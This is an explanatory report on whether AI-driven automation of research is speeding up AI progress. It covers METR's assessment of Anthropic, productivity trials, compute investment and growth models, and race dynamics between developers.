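The terms of access let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found especially informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He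 agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a reputation for rapid progress might attract investors. But METR judged that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which a company trying to exaggerate it would be unlikely to do. The 1.9 figure still deserves more confidence than the 80% figure because it comes from comparing test scores. The 80% figure relies on METR's reading of evidence that outsiders can't see and that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

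### Anthropic's figures on code and research

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

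Anthropic has also started an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people overseeing it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area.

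Even if AI did that 26% instantly, with people doing the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). For research to go twice as fast, most of the speedup would have to come from the larger share of work that people and AI do together, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

AI does well on some of Anthropic's tests of particular research skills. In one test, a model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. However, the goal and scoring method are fixed in advance, so the test does not measure whether a model can decide what is worth optimising.

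A second experiment gave AI agents more freedom. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

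The evidence is thinnest on choosing research directions. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a poor direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments when researchers had made mistakes, the 64% figure does not show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general. The increase between the two models is more informative, though it depends on Claude judging Claude models' suggestions fairly.

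### Why code counts and self-reports overstate the gain

Writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, partly because AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, those who worked both with and without AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use it, according to an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa (2026). People also use AI to write code they would otherwise have skipped because it took too much effort, such as a web page for watching a long experiment. This extra code may be useful, but much less so than the code they would have written by hand.

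Anthropic gives an example of work that would not have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The company had never thought the errors worth that much of anyone's time, so the fixes did not gain it four years of research. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

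Self-reports have a similar problem. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, employees using the company's best unreleased model put the factor at around 12 in informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

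Gains in speed can also overstate gains in value. An analyst who once needed five hours to make a chart by hand may now need half an hour. The analyst makes many more charts and truthfully reports making them ten times as fast. But most of the new charts would not have been worth five hours of work, so the value of the analyst's output has risen by much less than tenfold. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value.

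Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold productivity gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up in exchange for four hours of work from every employee for each hour they work now. Those hours would include meetings, thinking and writing as well as programming. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

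### From more code to faster progress

Kwa shows how to get from the amount of code to the pace of research in two steps. The first allows for the fact that programming is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on it, and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model (the Cobb-Douglas function), output then rises with the square root of the amount of code:

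output per researcher = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The second step allows for compute. Kwa borrows an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which labour has a weight of 0.55 in research progress and compute a weight of 0.45. If compute stays on its previous course, the gain in pace is

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

So an eightfold rise in code becomes less than a doubling of progress. The table applies the same two steps to other starting points.

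| Case | Code per engineer | Output per researcher | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure, taken at face value | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| Same figure if AI uses 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| What a doubled pace would require | 12.4× | 3.5× | 2× |

The last row works backwards from a doubled pace to the labour it requires. Because labour is only one input, a company that doubles its pace through labour alone needs about 3.5 times as much of it. Sustaining that pace takes still more labour, because ideas become harder to find. A sustained doubling therefore suggests a large and growing contribution from AI, unless something other than labour caused it. Anthropic's safety policy also uses a doubled pace as a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared in November that it had met this threshold, based on the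 models it expected to build rather than those it had.

The result of Kwa's first step depends little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of thinking and experiment design. Output per researcher stays between 2.75 and 2.91 times the old level across a wide range of assumptions, because two effects nearly cancel out. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time programming, so AI must have made programming far faster for them still to produce eight times the code. That frees a lot of time for everything else. If extra code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time programming, and a smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

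The result is more sensitive to how much time programming used to take. If it was 30% rather than half, output per researcher rises only 1.9-fold and the pace of research 1.4-fold. If AI also makes non-programming work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's estimate of the rise in output per researcher goes from 2.8-fold to 3.2-fold. Kwa settles on about 2.5-fold for programming agents alone, and notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. The weight of 0.55 is also uncertain. If full-scale experiments are as hard to replace as some economists suspect, extra labour would add less.

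The formula can also test the self-reports. If every researcher at Anthropic had been four times as productive in March, the pace of research would have risen 2.1-fold, yet Anthropic wrote in April that the gain was well short of a doubling. Twelvefold productivity in October would make the pace 3.9 times as fast, which is above the highest figure that METR said would not surprise it. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written shortly before the announcement of Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Even if that had applied to all research labour, the pace would have risen only 1.3-fold.

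### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect without relying on self-reports. From February to June 2025, METR studied experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

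The trial tested tools from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it provides little evidence about AI in late 2026. It is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether AI is helping them, let alone by how much. People at Anthropic have far more practice with the tools, but nobody has shown that their estimates are better calibrated.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers who liked AI most had become reluctant to take part.

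Some developers refused to join METR's study because it would make them do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose AI saves no time on half of a developer's tasks and 90% on the other half. If the developer submits only the first half, the trial will show no time savings. METR also had trouble measuring time, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

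Neither trial contradicts the 2026 assessment of Anthropic, because the developers were maintaining open-source software without unreleased models or a leading company's compute. But the trials do weaken any argument based on how fast people feel they are working.

### An earlier acceleration, in 2024

AI progress had already sped up once, when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI connects both speedups with the rise of *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the growing use of reinforcement learning to train them.

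Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully on four measures: the index, the time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the later part. For three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly rising curves predicted almost as well, so the data do not show whether the pace changed once or kept increasing.

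Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused on training models for these conditions. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

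The timing also fits the explanation imperfectly. The index began rising faster in April 2024, but OpenAI did not release o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, until September. Epoch AI notes that several changes, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer, came within a few months of each other, and their effects cannot be separated in the data.

This history gives reason to doubt that AI research automation causes every acceleration. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code until early 2025, so AI assistance can hardly explain why the industry's progress nearly doubled in pace in 2024. A change in training methods apparently could have about as large an effect as the one METR measured two years later.

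This kind of acceleration may be temporary. While reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a developer's compute, the developer can increase it tenfold without buying many more chips. Once it takes up half, it can at most double before the developer has to buy more. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, therefore predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, from about tenfold a year towards the earlier rate of about threefold. Growth in Anthropic's scores on its own index had not slowed by October 2026, but the index could keep rising at the same rate even if growth in time horizons slowed.

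### Separating AI assistance from new training methods

Timing can help distinguish the two causes. A new training method can raise the pace as soon as a company adopts it, whereas help from AI should have grown more gradually, along with its use. Applying Kwa's formula to Anthropic's code figures gives a pace of about 1.3 times the old one in the last quarter of 2025, 1.6 in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.8 in the second. Yet Rodriguez describes a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025, when AI assistance was probably too small to explain the whole change. This agrees with METR's view that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards.

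Model size is another possible cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores with Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new, larger class than its predecessors. If so, part of the jump came from a one-time increase in compute, and progress in later models should have slowed towards the old pace. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal tests than to Epoch AI's. The unreleased models kept improving rapidly, which is evidence against a purely temporary jump. But METR measured those gains on Anthropic's own index, so they don't rule out such tuning. Independent tests on tasks that Anthropic had never seen would help to check for it.

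Comparing companies would also help. Suppose two developers use similar training methods, but one has much better AI for its own research. If both speed up equally, the shared methods are the more likely cause. If only the developer with better AI pulls ahead, AI assistance becomes a more plausible cause. This comparison would need scores for unreleased models and records of AI use from both companies, but METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

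A company could measure the speedup most directly by giving its newest model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others, then counting how many confirmed improvements to training each group produced with the same compute. The other teams would keep the previous model, which would avoid the refusals to work without AI that spoiled METR's second trial. The measured speedup would be too low if the teams shared their discoveries, because the teams with the older model would benefit too. A company in a close race might also be unwilling to withhold its best model from some of its researchers.

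Even a perfect experiment would have to deal with the overlap between the two causes. AI may help to discover the new training method, so it makes more sense to estimate how much later people would have found the method on their own than to ask which of the two caused the acceleration. If AI agents find it in October and human researchers would have found it in December, AI has brought it forward by two months, however large the resulting jump in scores. Anthropic has some of the records needed for such an estimate, including who contributed to which advance and what its agents did without help. METR saw them, but the published report leaves out too much for anyone else to repeat the analysis.

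## Revenue, investment and chips

AI research requires money for chips, whether people or machines do it. A developer with a more capable model can earn more revenue, or persuade investors that it soon will. The money buys data centres and chips, and the extra compute helps produce the next model. This loop reinforces itself, as automated research does, but each cycle takes much longer because it involves manufacturing chips, building data centres and borrowing money.

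### From a better model to more compute

A better model can bring in money within months. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026.

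A changing mix of companies could produce much of the apparent faster-than-exponential growth. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company starts with 9 units of revenue and triples every year, while another starts with 1 unit and grows tenfold, their total goes from 10 to 37, then 181, then 1,243. The total's yearly growth rises from 3.7-fold to 6.9-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd also doubted that Anthropic could keep up its early 2026 pace, because there was not enough compute to serve that many customers.

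Companies can borrow to invest before revenue arrives. Fortune (2026) reports that investors have bought technology companies' debt with terms of 30 and 40 years, and in some cases 100. Alphabet, Google's parent company, increased its long-term debt from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025.

Turning the money into working compute is the slowest step. In the summer of 2026, the software company Oracle had signed $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres. They should start between its 2027 and 2029 financial years, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). Suppliers are trying to shorten the wait. AI Central's *Some Assembly Required* describes a plan by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to sell shipping containers with 504 chips already installed. Nvidia claims that they cut site setup time from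 about six months to fourteen days. But manufacturers still have to make the chips, and each container's racks need about 1.3 to 1.6 megawatts of power.

Training a leading model then takes about three more months. On these figures, the full loop might take half a year for a company that can rent finished capacity, and three years or more for one that has to wait for a new site.

### Spending ahead of earnings

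In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta forecast about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, roughly 60% more than in 2025, according to *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026). By October the plans had grown to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also includes SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and puts the total as high as $828 billion.

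Three of the four largest spenders now have negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses generate. The quarterly figures in the table come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
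| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

AI does not account for all of this. For example, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter, although its free cash flow would have been negative even without it. Some suppliers delivered data-centre capacity to Microsoft late, which held down its spending and made its figure look better than it might have.

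In the first nine months of 2026, these four companies and Oracle together put $556.9 billion into capital spending, more than the $542.9 billion they generated from their operations. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, found that this had not happened before in data going back to 2011. Amazon alone raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

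The loop therefore depends partly on current earnings and partly on expectations of future revenue. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% year on year at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's, as 王 reports. But the five companies' operating cash flow rose by only 29% while their capital spending doubled, and investors are covering the difference because they expect much higher revenue later. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has compared the current spending to the company's first cloud data centres, which it spent years building before demand caught up. Those data centres cost a fraction of what the industry is spending now, as The Next Web notes in *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*.

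### How fast compute is growing

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, a doubling time of less than five months. They connect that surge with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's H100 chip. Some of the data suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

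The doubling time has therefore lengthened, and the investment loop has lately produced nearly steady exponential growth. More chips cannot easily explain why capabilities began to improve faster in 2024 and again in late 2025. METR's finding that Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster supports this.

A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth has to slow once the leading companies hold most of the chip supply.

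Spending and chip prices together roughly account for the 2.5-fold growth. The four companies Fitzgerald covers spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Todd estimates that the price of compute has historically fallen about 30% a year. At prices 30% lower, 84% more money buys about 2.6 times as much compute. The match is rough because capital budgets also pay for land and buildings, and chip rental prices rose 30% over a few months in early 2026. But it suggests that if spending stopped growing, the compute sold each year would still rise by about 40%.

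Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw compute. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the combined capacity of all AI chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold for agent work, while their combined peak computing speed rose 2.6-fold. An agent keeps a long record of its task in memory, so its speed depends heavily on how much memory a chip has and how quickly the chip can read it. Nvidia's newer chips improved most in these respects.

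The 4.6-fold growth may not last. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the estimate, gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 and explains why Epoch AI expects a slowdown. Moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 multiplied each chip's calculated agent capacity by eight, but the next step should multiply it by only about 2.2. The estimate is also theoretical, and in a check with one open-weight model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated output.

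### How growing compute strengthens automated research

In the growth equation for fully automated research, software quality A grows at the rate

δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

where C is the compute that runs the automated researchers. If C is fixed and r, the ratio λ/β, is below 1, the loop dies out.

Growing compute changes this result because C^λ rises while A^(λ−β) falls. Software growth settles at the rate where the two effects cancel:

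λ × (growth rate of C) = (β − λ) × (growth rate of A)

Dividing by β and rearranging gives

growth rate of A = r/(1 − r) × growth rate of C

At r = 0.5, software quality doubles once for every doubling of compute, and at r = 0.8 it doubles four times. A research loop that is too weak to sustain itself can therefore still multiply the effect of new chips, although software progress would take years to reach these rates. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even with fixed compute, and each doubling of compute speeds it up by a further factor of 2^λ.

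The formula assumes that compute matters only for running AI researchers. If experiments are the scarce input and extra labour cannot replace them, software quality instead grows at r times the growth rate of the number of useful experiments. That number does not grow if useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading models and those models grow as fast as the supply of chips. The table shows the effect of these assumptions when r = 0.8 and compute doubles every nine months.

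| Assumption | Long-run doubling time of software quality |
|---|---|
| Compute stays fixed | Keeps getting longer |
| Compute grows and runs more automated researchers | 2¼ months |
| Compute grows, but small experiments are the scarce input | About 11 months |
| Compute grows, but only experiments the size of leading models are useful | Keeps getting longer |

For comparison, Ho and Whitfill's figure of threefold growth a year in software efficiency corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.6 months. Depending on what limits research, the same growth in chips could therefore support progress either much faster than today's or slower than today's. Over the past year, the number of agents that the world's chips could run grew faster than the computing speed available for the agents' experiments, which makes experiments more likely to be the limit.

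AI companies also have to split their chips between research and customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. No company's supply of compute grows that fast, so this use must either take chips from other work or grow more slowly.

Better software also makes each chip more valuable, because the chip can do more paid work. Todd argues that if AI systems could fully replace office workers, the price of compute could rise towards office wages of about $50 an hour, compared with about $2 an hour to rent one H100 in spring 2026. Higher prices would justify building more data centres, but would also make experiments more expensive for any laboratory that rents its chips.

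### AI that designs and builds chips

So far, AI has increased the supply of chips mainly by attracting money. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways AI could increase the supply directly. In the *chip technology* loop, AI does the research now done by chip designers, chip manufacturers and the companies that make their machines. The same factories then produce better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots do all the physical work as well, from mining raw materials to building and operating factories. More factories make more chips, which run AI that can design better robots.

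| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

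Forethought's estimate of the chance of acceleration rises to 90% when all three loops run together. Forethought calls its estimates very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

To see how much the delays matter, suppose a turn takes three months for software, a year for chip technology and three years for chip production, and each turn adds 10%. After three years, software has completed 12 turns and grown by 214%, while chip technology has grown by 33% and chip production by 10%. To keep up with software, one round of factory building would have to more than triple output.

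The slower loops have better odds because their returns look higher. Historically, each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings of the compute a dollar can buy. In chip production, if robots can build everything they need, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and more than that if the robots also improve.

Both arguments have weaknesses. The historical figure for hardware covers all research inputs, including equipment and materials, and AI that does only the thinking would supply just part of them. Experienced engineers also pass on much of the knowledge in chip research to their apprentices without writing it down, so developers have little data to train AI on. The robot argument sets aside shortages of natural resources, though Forethought replies that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. The argument also requires robots that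 can do every job in the supply chain, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

Bottlenecks can also move. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main constraints on AI chip production in 2025 were fast memory and advanced packaging, the assembly of processors and memory into a finished unit. A better processor design would have improved the performance of each finished unit, but it would not have increased the supply of memory.

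In the research equation, both hardware loops would make C grow faster, and eventually at a rising rate. Forethought considers it plausible that the software and chip technology loops will be too weak to accelerate by themselves, and that all three loops together will start at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, then speed up until AI doubles within months. In a faster scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories sooner, which would shorten the long hardware delays before they slowed progress.

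### If expectations fall

A fall in expectations would not immediately stop the growth of compute, because companies have already committed to paying for much of it. In October 2026, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have not yet started, some of them lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Some of the total is unrelated to data centres. Reuters notes that if demand for AI disappoints, companies will have trouble getting rid of the leased capacity.

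The world's stock of compute would keep growing even if chip sales stopped rising. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the past year's sales make up about 60% of all the compute ever sold. If sales then stayed flat, the stock would grow by 60% the next year and 37.5% the year after. If sales instead fell by half, it would still grow by 30% in the first year. These figures ignore chips that wear out. Owners with idle chips would also have reason to rent them out cheaply, and researchers could then run more experiments than before the slump.

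But a company that leases a building does not have to fill it with chips, so long commitments delay a slowdown without ruling it out. Lower revenue could still mean less capital, less compute and slower improvement, which could reduce revenue further.

Weak revenue is the most direct cause. The consultancy Bain & Co. estimated that the construction boom would need about $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. In the third quarter of 2026, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion, a rate of $440 billion a year, and much of that was unrelated to AI. When Bain made its estimate, Alphabet expected to spend at most $93 billion a year, less than half its plan for 2026, so the revenue needed is probably higher now. Oracle has also warned that its customers' contracts may not match its new leases, which generally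 run for 15 to 19 years.

Tight credit could reverse the loop before revenue disappoints, because spending now depends on outside money. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly over worries about AI spending. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a week earlier investors had reacted badly to Meta results that looked strong at first glance. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) adds that rising borrowing costs could make debt-funded expansion more expensive. The companies have also used up their easiest source of spare cash. Murugaboopathy found that five of them had cut purchases of their own shares by 83% in a year, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion over nine months. The six largest spenders will therefore need willing lenders for some time. S&P Global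 Ratings, a credit-rating agency, expects them to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 王.

Shortages of power and chips slow the loop but, unlike a collapse in demand, don't remove the reason to continue it. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because of late deliveries, even though its cloud business was growing faster than before. Day and Bang report that data-centre construction has strained energy supplies and brought developers into conflict with communities over power and water. Shortages like these limit how much compute a company can add, but they also raise the price of existing compute, which strengthens the incentive to build.

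### GATE, a model of investment and automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents an economic model of the whole loop. In each period, the simulated economy divides its output between consumption and investment. Some of the investment goes into chips, chip factories and data centres, and some into research on hardware and software. These investments together determine *effective compute*, which is physical compute adjusted for better algorithms.

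Effective compute then determines how much work AI can do. Compute for training raises the share of tasks that AI can perform, and compute for running models raises the number of "digital workers" available for those tasks. Automation increases output, which leaves more to invest in the next round. Several things slow this loop. Expanding the stock of chips quickly carries extra costs, tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest of the economy, and energy and the heat from computation also limit growth.

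GATE assumes that a benevolent planner makes every investment decision to maximize people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. In the basic version, the planner also knows the future and may well spend heavily before AI has earned anything, because the eventual gains are certain. Negative cash flow alone therefore does not prove that investors are making a mistake, but GATE cannot show whether their expectations are correct. In an optional version, the planner is uncertain how much compute automation will require and learns from results, which Epoch AI expects to make investment more cautious.

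Epoch AI lists many other simplifications. GATE leaves out the supply and quality of training data and treats progress in algorithms as a single number, although some innovations are far more useful in large models than in small ones. Its list of tasks never changes, so automation creates no new kinds of work. In the model, workers who lose their jobs either move smoothly to other tasks or never work again. GATE also leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, which could make its forecasts of economic growth too low.

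The planner is GATE's most doubtful assumption for the question of speed. A planner never runs out of credit, so GATE cannot represent a panic among lenders like the ones that could reverse the real loop. A planner also has no rivals. Real companies may invest too little in research because others share the benefits, which GATE has an optional setting for, but they may also invest more than a planner would because they are afraid of losing. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Day and Bang that the four largest spenders see AI compute as a market in which the winner takes all or most, and that "none of them is willing to lose."

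## Competition between companies and between states

A developer that delays a new model for more testing loses a few months of revenue, and if it has rivals, it may also lose customers, staff and investors to whichever company releases first. Companies can therefore end up moving faster than any of them would choose to without rivals, and so can states that worry about what another state would do with a lead.

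### Why restraint can look pointless

Being first is worth most if one winner takes most of the market, as the largest investors in AI compute seem to expect. Fear of a particular rival adds to the pressure to move quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns of a commercial "race to the bottom", but also writes that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. If a developer believes somebody else will build the system anyway, its own restraint seems to change only who leads.

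Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma in *Against racing to AGI*, then argue against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Suppose two developers each choose between racing and taking care, and rate the results on a made-up scale. Each gets 3 if both take care and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful developer gets 1. Each developer gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

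The argument depends on how the developers rank the outcomes. Being the only one to race might be worth only 2.5 if it carried a large enough risk of a disaster that hurt everyone. Each developer would then prefer to take care if it trusted the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

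### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Real developers can also cut safety by degrees. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a model in which each team chooses how much safety to give up:

- n teams compete to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
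- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. With probability s its AI works, and the winner gets 1 while every other team gets 1 − e. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score, which is a large advantage if µ is small and a minor one if µ is large.

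Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with µ = 2 and e = 1.

**Neither team knows any capabilities, even its own.** The equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1, which here gives 2/2 = 1. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a 1% risk of disaster to the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects cancel out, so neither team gains by cutting safety. The stronger team wins 0.5 to 0.2, with no risk of disaster.

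When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), which here equals c/2. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker team 0.6. The stronger team wins by 0.75 to 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 25%.

**Both teams know both capabilities.** The weaker team knows it is behind and, with enmity at its maximum, has nothing to lose, so it drops all precautions and scores 1.2. To avoid falling behind, the stronger team can keep a safety level of at most 0.3, which makes the risk of disaster 70%.

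More information can also lower the risk. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3 instead of 1.2, the stronger team could take every precaution and still win by 0.5 to 0.3. Making the teams' capabilities public would then remove the risk, which would be 25% if each team knew only its own capability. Information is dangerous when the teams are close, because the leader then learns that it could lose by being careful.

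The next table shows the risk of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Case | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same, with enmity halved (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

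Lower enmity makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this idea by extending the model to companies that promise in advance to share very large profits, so that losing matters less. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. In the last row, where capability matters little and enmity is moderate, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, so the original model has exceptions to its best-known result.

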